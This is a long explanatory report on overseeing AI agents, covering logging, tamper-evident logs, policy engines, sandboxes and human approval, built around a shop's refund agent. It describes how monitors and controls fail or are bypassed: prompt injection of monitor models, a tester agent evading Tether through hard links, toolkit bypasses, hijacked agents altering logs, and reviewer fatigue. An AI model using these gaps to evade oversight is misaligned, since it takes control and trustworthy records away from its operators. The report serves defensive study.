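The kernel monitor covers the most paths but provides the least information about what an action means. Its records also include events from unrelated programs on the same machine, which someone has to filter out. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system gives a reviewer more detail, but the number of paths covered stays at five. Toyoda and colleagues sorted existing products by placement and found that most were in positions that cover fewer paths.

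They then tested real controls. A script carried out 15 fixed actions on a working installation while a separate sensor in the kernel recorded what happened. ActPlane, a control that works in the operating system, checked seven of the 15. All 15 were of kinds that the kernel position covers by design, so the shortfall comes from the tool. ActPlane checks only the system events for which its developers have written a hook, a piece of code that runs when the event occurs. A buyer who hears that a product "works at kernel level" should therefore ask which events it covers.

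In another run, the harness's permission system and a gateway together checked a different seven actions. The two arrangements combined would have checked 14 of the 15, although no run combined them. This is good support for the researchers' advice to pair a control in the harness with a monitor in the operating system.

The 15 test actions covered only four of the 15 kinds of path, so most of the comparison rests on analysis of the designs. The script replayed the same actions every time, without a language model, so the test is repeatable but doesn't show how often a real agent would use each path. The shop's agent might send nearly all its ordinary actions through tool servers, in which case even a plain gateway would record most of what it does. The remaining paths matter mainly when something goes wrong.

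A control can also cover an action and still handle it wrongly. In guardscope's terms, a control has "checked" an action if the action reached a point where a rule could apply. If the shop owner mistypes the refund limit as €1,000, the control will check a €900 refund and let it through.

### Can anyone trust the log?

Many self-hosted agents store their history on the machine they run on, so without a sandbox, a hijacked agent might be able to change the record of what it did. The simplest protection is to send each record to another machine straight away, using a credential that can add records but not alter or delete them.

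This doesn't help if the person in charge of that other machine has a reason to change the log. A *tamper-evident* log makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. Changing a single character of the text produces a different code, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second text that gives the same one. The logging program computes a code for each record from the record itself and the code before it:

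code₅ = H(code₄, record₅)

Suppose record 5 is a refund of €380 and someone changes it to €38. The stored code₅ no longer matches the record. The forger can compute a new code₅, but code₆ depends on code₅, so every later code has to change too. Someone who controls the entire log can recalculate them all, so the operator needs to regularly deposit the latest code with someone independent, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. Any later change to records written before a deposit will then conflict with the deposited code. Records written since the last deposit don't have this protection.

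A chain of codes proves that nobody has changed the records since the deposit, but not that they were accurate to begin with or that the harness recorded everything. To check that the records are complete, the shop needs a source that its agent doesn't control, such as Stripe's own list of refunds. If a refund appears on that list but not in the traces, either the traces are incomplete or someone else has been using the shop's key.

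All of these methods depend on the builder wanting a log. On a self-hosted agent, the builder controls the recording code and, where a single line turns it on, can turn it off by deleting that line. Nothing alerts the framework's maintainer, and an outsider who receives no traces can't tell whether the agent is idle or its recording is off. A legal duty to keep logs can make it unlawful to turn off recording for some agents, but doesn't make it technically harder. Many builders will have innocent reasons for turning it off, such as the cost of storage or a wish to protect customers' privacy.

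The builder of an agent can't prevent or erase records held by platforms, model providers and outside services. For the version of the shop's agent that runs entirely in the back room, the only such records may be those held by the shop's mail service and Stripe.

### The privacy cost

The recording that would settle a dispute over the lamp also copies a customer's name, address and complaint into another database. A trace that stores the full input of all three model calls contains three copies of the email. Traces can also contain secrets. In Bitsight's test, an agent revealed the company's Anthropic key, and a full trace would have stored that key where anyone with access to the traces could read it.

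Holloran warns that a company's monitoring service probably has looser access controls than its customer database. OpenTelemetry tells makers of recording software to leave content out by default, citing storage costs, regulation, and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. A builder can record no content, store it in the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry suggests storing content in the spans for situations such as testing before launch. For agents in real use that handle sensitive data or produce many records, it recommends separate storage. The shop could then let its developer see the timings and errors but let only the owner open the emails. The builder can also run code that edits messages before they are stored, for example to remove card numbers.

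Separate storage makes it easier to set different retention periods. EU data-protection law allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it for their stated purpose. The shop can keep timings and token counts for years with little risk if they aren't linked to a customer. Emails and refund details are more sensitive, but the shop may need them for several months as evidence for the bank, because customers can dispute a card payment long after the purchase.

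Removing a record from a tamper-evident log breaks the chain of codes, so the usual approach is to keep the email outside the chain and include only its hash. The shop can then delete the email when the retention period ends, and the chain can still be verified. If the content is short or predictable, someone could guess it and check the guess against the hash. Adding a random number to the content before hashing, and deleting that number along with the content, prevents this. Builders have to design much of this themselves. OpenTelemetry's document still lists a common format for references to stored content as future work.

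### From traces to alerts

Few owners will read traces every day, so most monitoring depends on a program that searches them for signs of trouble. The program can use the default fields alone to flag any trace in which a refund has no order lookup before it, any hour with more than ten refunds, or any run that uses five times the normal number of tokens. In one of AgentSight's tests, a research agent kept repeating a failed web search, and the unusual number of requests was enough to trigger a closer look. For an alert on refunds above €100, the builder also has to record the amount.

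To save storage, many companies keep only a sample of their traces. This works well for measuring average speed, but if a company keeps one trace in ten, an alert that runs on the stored traces will miss nine out of ten one-off incidents. In a small business, an agent that can spend money produces few enough traces that the owner can keep them all.

Simple rules can't determine whether a refund makes sense given what the customer wrote, so some monitors, including AgentSight and AgentLoupe, pass the trace to a second language model. That model receives the same hostile email as the first, and Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tether* that such monitors are themselves open to prompt injection. Neither AgentSight's nor AgentLoupe's developers measured error rates. AgentLoupe's model gave its findings in the two staged attacks confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90, but these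 are the model's own estimates, and two cases are too few to show whether they are accurate.

Another limitation is that the span for a refund closes after Stripe has answered, so an alert based on it can prevent the next bad refund but not the one that triggered the alert. Preventing that one requires a check before the action, often by a policy engine, a program that allows or refuses each proposed action according to written rules.

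Google DeepMind researchers and university colleagues developed Tether, a monitor of this second type, and did measure its errors. Tether runs each command that an agent proposes in a disposable layer over the machine's files, holds back any network requests, and works out from the system events what the command would do. If the rules allow the command, its changes take effect. Tether also tracks earlier steps. In the researchers' example, it lets an agent upload a status report to a website, but blocks the same upload command after the agent copies a confidential inventory into the report.

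Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on two collections of runs by coding agents. One contained 199 hostile and 218 harmless runs, and the other contained 145 hostile and 1,372 harmless runs. Among the runs Tether is designed to handle, it blocked every attack, and it wrongly stopped 2.3% of the harmless runs in the first collection and 5.0% in the second.

The perfect detection rate excludes two groups of runs. The first involved outside systems, such as databases, that Tether can't follow in detail, although it can block all contact with them. The second consisted of attacks that were harmful only because of their meaning and broke no rule about files, privileges or network traffic. A fraudulent email that persuades the shop's agent to refund a lamp that never broke is an attack of this kind. The results are therefore encouraging for agents that run commands on a computer, but provide little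 evidence about agents that handle refunds.

The false-alarm rates are more useful to the shop, at least as a rough guide to what a carefully built monitor can achieve. If its agent processes 1,000 emails a month and one of them is hostile, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate that never misses an attack will raise about 51 alerts, 50 of them false. At a 2.3% rate, the total falls to about 24. The owner could reduce the work by reviewing only alerts on runs that include a refund. If one run in five does, and false alarms are spread evenly, about ten alerts a month would remain at the 5% rate. But the owner would then miss an email that tricks the agent into sending out another customer's order history without issuing a refund.

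## How are rules on an agent's actions written and enforced?

The shop's owner can put the €100 refund limit in the *prompt*, the text that tells the model how to do its job. The owner can also use a *guardrail*, a check that screens a model's inputs, outputs or proposed actions, often using another model. A third option is to write the limit as a fixed rule for a policy engine. The same limit can go in all three places, but they differ in how certain it is to be enforced.

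### What each can guarantee

Putting a rule in the prompt does not guarantee that an agent will follow it. Microsoft's specification for agent controls, published in June 2026, points out that the model receives such instructions in the same stream of text as retrieved documents and anything an attacker has written. Even without an attacker's hidden text, the model may break a rule when a user insists. In a test described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a simulated customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, although the prompt explicitly forbade it.

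A guardrail that uses a model can assess meaning. It might detect that a customer's story about a broken lamp doesn't make sense, which is hard to express as a fixed rule. But its judgement can be wrong or change from one run to the next. Sistla and colleagues compared their policy engine, Tether, with the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, in which a model reviews each command. Auto mode caught 91.6% of 344 attack runs and wrongly stopped 9.7% of 1,590 harmless ones. When given Tether's written rules, it wrongly stopped only 3.5% of the harmless runs, but it also caught fewer attacks (89.2%). Tether caught all of the attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of the harmless runs, although the comparison leaves out the runs that Tether can't handle.

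A policy engine returns the same decision whenever the call, the rules and the recorded history are the same. It can therefore guarantee that a forbidden action will not happen, under two conditions set out in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026). Every relevant action must pass through the engine, and the engine must receive accurate facts about it. Guardscope's comparison of control positions showed how often the first condition fails. Even when both conditions hold, the engine doesn't guarantee that the rule is sensible or that the agent will finish its job.

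### Three rules for the refund agent

Suppose the owner wants no refund above €100, only one refund per order, and no refund until the agent has looked up the order. With H as the record of completed actions, the rules are:

```
allow refund(order, amount) only if
    amount <= 100
    and H contains no refund for this order
    and H contains a successful lookup of this order
```

The agent now proposes three refunds for the broken lamp in order 1042. It looks up the order between the first and second proposals, and the customer writes again on Tuesday.

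| Proposed call | At most €100 | One refund per order | Lookup first | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00: refund(1042, €38) | Met | Met | Broken | Refuse |
| Monday, 9:01: refund(1042, €38) | Met | Met | Met | Allow |
| Tuesday, 14:30: refund(1042, €38) | Met | Broken | Met | Refuse |

The three calls are identical, so an engine that checked only the call would reach the same decision each time. That is enough to enforce the €100 limit, because a request for €380 exceeds it whatever happened before. To enforce the lookup rule and the one-refund rule, the engine needs a record of earlier actions.

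That memory must also outlast a single run. Tuesday's email starts a new run, whose history doesn't include Monday's refund, so the engine has to keep its own list of refunds or check the shop's order records. If two emails about the same order arrive together, both runs could find no earlier refund and pay. To prevent this, the engine has to reserve the order before it releases the payment. If the connection to Stripe fails halfway, the engine has to check whether the payment went through before allowing another attempt.

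### Rules on single calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies rules to individual tool calls. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might name a refund tool and require an amount of at most 100. By default, Progent refuses any call that matches no rule and returns an error, so the agent can try something else.

Progent can also have a model write rules for each task. The model drafts them from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can hold together, then compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that rule set P allows, the change takes effect automatically when

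A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old),

which means that the new rules allow nothing the old ones refused. Any other change requires approval. A hidden instruction might persuade the rule-writing model to permit emails to an attacker, but the solver would then detect the wider permission. What happens next depends on the approver, which can be a person or an automatic setting.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler format, in which each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a different action, or tell the model to reconsider, though this last option makes the result depend on a model's judgement again.

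### Rules on the order of calls

Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C, which keeps a list of the agent's tool calls, their results and relevant facts from the tools' databases. Its rule language includes terms such as *before* and *after*. One rule requires the agent to find the customer by email address before it opens an order. The search must have succeeded, and the order must exist and belong to that customer. The shop's lookup rule needs the same conditions, or a lookup of another customer's order would satisfy it.

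For the PayPal case, Agent-C used a rule that compares the proposed payment method with the one on record. The agent refused the request and passed the customer to a human.

Agent-C also intervenes earlier than most engines. With an open-weight model, it checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. If the call is about to break a rule, Agent-C goes back a few words and has the model continue differently. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to discard the whole call and request another.

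### Rules on where information came from

A legitimate reply and a leak can involve the same sequence of calls. In both cases, the shop's agent reads an email, looks up an order and sends an answer. Telling them apart requires knowing whose order it is and who supplied the recipient's address.

FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues' system, records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with links to whatever may have influenced it. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for querying databases. The main example is:

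```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a)
```

FORGE refuses an action that sends something outside, was influenced by untrusted material, and carries sensitive data. The labels spread along the links, so a summary of a tainted email is tainted, and so is a reply based on that summary.

Applied literally, this rule would stop the shop's agent from answering any question about an order, because every such reply responds to an outsider's email and contains customer data. The shop needs a narrower rule that allows replies only to the email address on the order record. An attacker could then still email the agent, but couldn't choose where it sends another customer's details.

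According to Palumbo and colleagues, CaMeL separates the sequence of actions from the data by planning first and then executing the plan. For the shop, the plan could be to extract an order number, look up the order and write to the customer on record. A malicious email might supply a false order number, but it couldn't add a step that exports the customer list. This approach suits routine work better than a request such as "do what Alice's email asks", where the agent can't plan until it has read the email.

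Tether tracks confidential data from file to file with labels, which range from Public to Secret in Sistla and colleagues' setup. A copy gets the original's label, and reading a file can raise the label on everything in the agent's working memory. The rules are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. The researchers proved seven properties of their 24 rules, including that Secret data never leaves the local network, however many steps an agent takes.

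The proofs assume that Tether correctly translates what happens on the machine into actions such as "copy" and "upload". The researchers tested this assumption by telling another agent to break the rules. At first it succeeded in 40% of attempts, partly because Tether didn't follow *hard links*, which give one file several names. After the researchers fixed the gaps, none of the attempts succeeded.

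### What the tests found

The table gives the main results for the systems here that have published measurements. AgentDojo and ASB are collections of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads. τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench simulate customer service for businesses such as a retailer and an airline.

| System | Test | Attacks or compliance, without → with | Completed tasks, without → with |
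|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Successful attacks 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent | ASB, GPT-4o | Successful attacks 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| AgentSpec | Coding agents with risky instructions | More than 90% of unsafe actions stopped | 25.5% → 37.4% in Kamath and colleagues' retail test, Qwen3-32B |
| Agent-C | τ-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Compliance 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
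| Agent-C | τ-bench, GPT-5 | Compliance 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
| FORGE | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | Successful attacks 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE | τ²-bench airline, three models | Not an attack test | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| Tether | Two collections of coding-agent runs | All 344 attacks within its scope stopped | 4.7% of harmless runs wrongly stopped |

The near-perfect safety results show mainly that the engines enforce the rules their developers wrote. Agent-C scores 100% largely because it is designed to prevent the violations its rules describe. Sistla and colleagues refined Tether's rules on benchmark runs, so false alarms would probably be more common on unfamiliar tasks.

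Progent's figures are more informative because a model wrote most of the rules and the researchers simulated a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the rules instead, the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

FORGE's results show that enforcing rules can lower or raise task completion, depending on the work. In AgentDojo, legitimate tasks often require the agent to act on information from outsiders, which can look much like an attack. A broad rule set that stopped consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted content reduced completed tasks to 33.2%. FORGE's narrower rules, which check where individual arguments came from, nearly doubled that figure with almost the same protection. In customer service, following company policy is part of the task, so refusing a forbidden action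 can help the agent succeed. Success on the airline tasks rose for Claude and GPT but fell slightly for Gemini.

Agent-C's gain in completed tasks calls for more caution, because its researchers count only tasks that the agent finishes without breaking a rule, so some of the gain reflects better compliance. They also tested other controls on open-weight models. Average compliance was 37.8% without any control, 73.8% with a guardrail called DynaGuard and 82.3% with AgentSpec. On the retail tasks with Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard cut the share of tasks completed from 25.5% to 9.6%, while Agent-C raised it to 53.3%.

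Checking a rule takes little time. AgentSpec needs milliseconds, and FORGE's median was under one millisecond in the airline test. Most of the delay comes from what the agent does after a refusal, such as reading the explanation and trying again. With FORGE, the average task time rose from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds in the airline test and from 5.9 to 7.7 seconds on AgentDojo. Progent adds model calls to write and update its rules, and Agent-C has the model redo rejected calls. Tether traces the machine's activity with a slow tool that delayed the researchers' experiments, and the paper suggests replacing it.

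Progent and FORGE were both tested against AgentDojo attacks using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. When a model resists more attacks by itself, an engine has fewer left to prevent. In Shi and colleagues' tests, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent, and 0.5% succeeded with it.

### Simple checks that raised task success

The shop may not need a special rule language. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) added four short Python checks to an airline agent in τ²-bench. The airline's tools would carry out any correctly formatted request, even a cancellation that company policy forbade. When the agent ran without the checks, 78% of its failures left the booking database wrong with no tool reporting an error.

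Each check read the database before the agent changed it and blocked any change that broke a rule. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs produced almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Of the 31 additional successes in the first set of runs, 25 came from tasks in which a check had blocked a change, which suggests that the checks caused the improvement.

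The checks worked especially well against a customer who gave false information to get an improper cancellation. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the checks, and in at most one of 16 without them. The check for this task used the airline's records, not the customer's claims.

The checks varied greatly in quality. The check on cancellations refused 161 times, always correctly, and was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The check on baggage refused 42 times and was wrong in 40 of them. Even a correct refusal didn't always help. In one task, the agent kept repeating the forbidden request until the run failed.

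The additional checks showed no benefit on the retail tasks, where the tools already rejected most forbidden requests. Success went from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be chance, and the researchers attribute most of it to a mistake in one of their checks. The shop can get the same protection by building its rules into the refund tool. If it uses Stripe's ready-made tool, it can put a small program of its own in front of that tool to enforce the rules.

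GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test. They wrote and tested the checks on the same tasks, and didn't try stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt. A clearer prompt might have produced part of the gain, though probably not with the deceptive customer.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Most builders will want a package that works with the framework they already use. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes seven free packages, including a policy engine, identity checks for agents and an emergency stop. The policy engine connects to LangChain, CrewAI and other frameworks at the points where they let outside code intervene. It accepts rules written in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, or in the established policy languages Rego and Cedar.

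Microsoft says that the engine takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per decision and that the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a widely used list from OWASP, a software-security organisation. According to PolicyLayer's *Microsoft AGT Proved Deterministic Enforcement. Where the Next Problem Starts*, Microsoft's internal test found violations in 26.67% of cases with safety instructions alone and none with the toolkit. PolicyLayer is a vendor in this market.

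A May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says that the toolkit doesn't detect prompt injection that corrupts an agent's reasoning, although Microsoft claimed in the announcement that the toolkit covers the hijacking of an agent's goals. The toolkit also doesn't detect when actions that are harmless separately are harmful together, so an agent with permission to read a database and post to Slack could publish the customer list. The 0.1-millisecond figure covers only the rule check, and controlled messages between agents on different machines take 5 to 50 milliseconds.

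The shop can therefore set up the €100 limit easily, but the one-refund and lookup rules take more work. Microsoft's June specification, which the company plans to build into the toolkit, lets rules refer to earlier tool calls, but the builder's own program has to supply that history with every check. If the program leaves out a refund made on Monday, the engine will approve a second one on Tuesday.

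A builder can also install the toolkit without noticing that it allows every action when no rules are loaded. Its dashboard may still describe the agent as "governed". Microsoft credits an outside security review with finding this problem and recommends a strict mode that blocks anything the rules don't explicitly allow.

Other outsiders have examined the toolkit's code and design, but they didn't repeat Microsoft's violation test. Rubinlake's *Agent Governance Toolkit* reports that one independent team published 15 ways to bypass the controls but judged the overall architecture sound in theory. flyingpenguin's *Authentication Bypass in Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit at 573f989* found that one version of the code failed to verify an agent's identity.

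*AgentKernel* (2026), which proposes a rival system, raises a more basic objection. Microsoft's engine runs inside the same program as the agent, so a hijacked agent that can run code there could change the rules or skip the check. This matters less for the shop's agent if it can only look up orders, issue refunds and send replies. For an agent that writes and runs its own programs, the builder should keep the engine in a separate process that the agent can't tamper with.

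### Who writes the rules?

Engines enforce mistaken rules as reliably as correct ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises this objection to Progent, whose guarantees depend on rules that people can easily get wrong or leave incomplete. Reddy and colleagues' baggage check is a good example. Sistla and colleagues compare writing such rules to writing them for SELinux, a Linux security system for which specialists took about five years to produce practical policies.

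Models can help write rules, but they also leave some cases uncovered. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote AgentSpec rules for robots, 95.6% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the original text has a rule, and that every rule has a basis in the text. Software can also find contradictions in the rules or, as with Tether, prove that they achieve a stated aim, though a person still has to state that aim correctly.

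A small builder may not be able to do any of this. Rubinlake points out that changing a rule in Microsoft's toolkit means editing a file, running tests and releasing a new version, which is a developer's job. The difficulty depends largely on what the agent can do. The shop's three refund rules are short enough for a freelance developer to write and for the owner to understand. The owner can have the developer test them on last month's refunds to see which ones the rules would have blocked. An agent with free access to a computer's files and commands is much harder to write rules for. Tether needed 24 rules and long lists of exceptions, so a small builder would do better to take away most of that access.

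### Harm within the rules

A customer who lies about a broken lamp can receive a €38 refund without breaking any of the shop's rules. Technical attacks can also use permitted actions. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested one set of rules on 22 constructed examples. The rules blocked all six prohibited actions and none of the 14 legitimate ones, but allowed both attacks designed to exploit their gaps. One was a request to send sensitive text to an approved address, which got through because the rule checked only the address.

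A more detailed rule could catch that case by also checking the content. But some harmful actions differ from harmless ones only in their meaning. In further runs outside their main test, Sistla and colleagues found that 22% to 28% required a judgement about content that no engine like Tether could make. A guardrail can help, for example by flagging a suspicious refund request for the owner. It will sometimes be wrong, so the fixed rules still need to limit the damage a mistake can do.

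The shop's rules do this only in part. A fraudster with one order can obtain at most €100, but someone with 30 orders, or 30 stolen customer accounts, could collect €3,000. A daily cap of €300 on total refunds would limit this loss, but the engine would need to keep track of the refunds it had allowed that day. On a busy day after Christmas, honest customers might then have to wait for the owner to approve their refunds.

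## How are agents confined, approved and stopped?

A daily cap on refunds limits the shop's loss even when a customer's lie gets past every other rule, because the cap doesn't depend on whether any single refund is justified. Several other restrictions also hold regardless of the model's output, because they limit what the agent can reach. They follow the security principle of *least privilege*, which gives each program only the access its job requires. According to TechTarget, organisations often ignore this principle when they set up agents, because an agent with fewer permissions is less useful.

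### What each restriction is worth to the shop

Suppose the shop has 1,000 recent orders that it could still refund, averaging €40 each, or €40,000 in total. The run for the broken lamp took 8.5 seconds. At that speed, an agent refunding one order after another would finish in under two and a half hours, and if it started at night, probably nobody would notice in time. The table shows each restriction as if it were the only rule in force. All the figures are invented.

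| Restriction | What goes wrong | Loss without it | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mailbox for the agent | The agent deletes every email it can reach | 20,000 emails, including the owner's own | 1,000 customer emails |
| Stripe key that permits only refunds | A thief copies the key | €40,000, plus any other harm the account permits | €40,000 |
| Key that expires after an hour | A thief finds the key in a log the next day | €40,000 | Nothing |
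| Cap of €300 a day | The agent issues refunds from Friday evening to Monday morning | €40,000 | €1,200 |
| Sandbox | A hidden instruction makes the agent search the computer | A file of 6,000 customers' details, and any saved passwords | Only what is in the agent's own folder |
| List of permitted network addresses | A malicious skill uploads the customer file to a stranger's server | 6,000 customers' details | Nothing by that route |

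The loss under the cap is €1,200 because Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday each have their own €300 allowance. The cap works only if the agent can't get around it, so the program that counts the refunds should run under an account the agent can't control and hold the only copy of the Stripe key.

A key that expires quickly protects against theft but not against a misbehaving agent, because the harness gets a new key whenever the old one expires. The network list has to allow the mail service, which the agent needs for its job, so the agent could still email the customer file to a thief unless another rule restricts who it writes to.

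Separate accounts also matter when several people use the same agent. United Nations University's *From laptop to organization* warns that OpenClaw puts all conversations into one shared context by default, so employees who share an installation can see each other's files and API keys.

### OpenShell

The chipmaker NVIDIA publishes OpenShell, a free program that runs agents in sandboxes and enforces its rules outside the agent's process. NVIDIA says a companion package, NemoClaw, sets up OpenClaw inside OpenShell with a single command.

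If the shop's agent ran in OpenShell, a refund request would go first to a *proxy*, a program outside the sandbox that relays network traffic. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, the proxy checks the request's destination and which program sent it. If the operator hasn't listed that combination, the proxy blocks the request and shows it to the operator for approval.

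The agent never receives the real Stripe key. It gets a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the key only when the request goes to an authorised address. If the agent that revealed Bitsight's Anthropic key had been running under OpenShell, it would probably have found only a placeholder.

OpenShell also uses the operating system's kernel to restrict which files the agent can access. By default, the agent can write to its working folder and a temporary folder, can read certain system folders, and can't open anything else. An operator has to create a new sandbox to change these limits, but can change network rules while the agent is running.

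Once a shop owner lists Stripe's address, the agent can send Stripe any request its key permits, unless the owner adds rules about types of request. Those rules start in "audit" mode, in which the proxy records violations but still forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends testing the rules in this mode and then switching to "enforce". If the owner forgets to switch, the proxy will keep forwarding requests that break the rules.

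Even in "enforce" mode, OpenShell's rules for ordinary web services check the kind of request and its address. They could limit the agent to refunds and lookups, but the €100 limit would need a check elsewhere. Sistla and colleagues point out another gap. They class OpenShell among systems with "stateless allowlists", which don't track whether a file has picked up confidential data on its way to a permitted address.

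### A sandbox that is off by default

OpenClaw has its own sandbox, but TechSpot reported that it was still off by default when version 2.0 came out in August 2026. The project's documentation, *Configuration — agent sandboxing*, confirms that the default mode is "off" and adds that the defaults it lists are the real ones, not examples.

OpenClaw's sandbox has fairly strict settings once an operator switches it on. The agent's commands run in a *container*, a closed-off environment on the same machine, with read-only system files and no network access. The agent also loses its scheduling and browser tools. But the Gateway and any tools the operator has exempted still run outside the container, and OpenClaw describes the sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary".

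The operator also has to choose between "all" mode, which covers every session, and "non-main", which leaves out the agent's main session. The short example in OpenClaw's guide uses "non-main". With that setting, if the shop's agent read customer emails in its main session, a hidden instruction could still make it run commands directly on the shop's computer, so the shop needs "all".

Turning on OpenClaw's sandbox takes some work. The default version needs Docker, and people who installed OpenClaw the usual way have to paste in a block of commands to build the container's contents. Skills that need the internet then stop working until the operator grants them access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" for this reason.

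Few newcomers will do this work unprompted, and version 2.0 makes them less likely to come across the sandbox setting. OpenClaw says its developers cut or simplified many settings and moved the rest out of the initial setup so that people could reach a first conversation faster. That is a reasonable aim, since many people found the product hard to install, but someone who finishes setup by chatting with the agent has little reason to look for a sandbox.

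According to a May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* guide, commands ran on the operator's machine without a prompt unless the operator tightened the settings. At that time, a newcomer who accepted every default had neither a sandbox nor a chance to refuse a command. In a July version, the default is safer in one case: OpenClaw refuses a command that needs approval if nobody can answer.

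Other defaults protect people who never open the settings. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the new installer stops any setup that would put OpenClaw on a network without a login. Docker's *Default security posture* says the company's sandboxes for agents block outgoing connections until a rule allows them.

Agents also differ in what they do when a sandbox fails. OpenClaw stops with an error if the container's contents are missing. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default shows a warning and runs the commands without a sandbox, according to its documentation. An expert will probably notice that warning, but a shop owner may not understand it.

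### Asking a person first

When an action is too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid, the harness can pause and show it to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two versions that Amazon Web Services offers. In one, the person confirms or refuses the action. In the other, the person can change it first, for example by reducing a €38 refund to €20.

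Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

To test attention directly, Anthropic also had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and adding the testers' refusals would have caught only six more commands.

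Anthropic published these results while making the automatic check the default in a product it sells. The testers also weren't risking their own files or money, so they may have been less careful than a shop owner would be. Neither point easily explains why testers who saw the dangerous command late did so much worse than those who saw it early.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in real work. *Habituation at the Gate* followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on each change fell by 22%. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects did not rise. The agents' code may have improved over the seven months of the study, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

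For this reason, software shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as evidence of what someone wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Google DeepMind researchers, cited in the Singapore Consensus, expect attackers to wear reviewers down with prompts or show them harmless-looking summaries.

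Many users turn permission prompts off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear. For example, one prompt asked permission to run a script without showing what the script would do.

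### Asking less often

If reviewers can run out of attention, asking them to approve fewer of an agent's actions can be safer than asking them to approve every one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument with two imaginary reviewers. One sees five risky requests and reads each carefully. The other has already approved 300 routine requests when a malicious one arrives, and approves it too.

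The benefit depends on how the software chooses what to ask about. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three methods on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each participant supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

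| Method | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| A model decides which actions need approval | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The participant sets rules for four categories | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

When a model sorted the actions, participants saw far fewer prompts and blocked almost as many unrequested actions. The model referred all seven unrequested actions to a person, so a participant had approved each one that went ahead.

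Rules that participants wrote themselves worked less well. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw. Participants who were asked about every action approved only 40.3%. The difference is partly because participants who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which left more permissive participants to answer them, but this can't explain why the rules blocked fewer actions overall.

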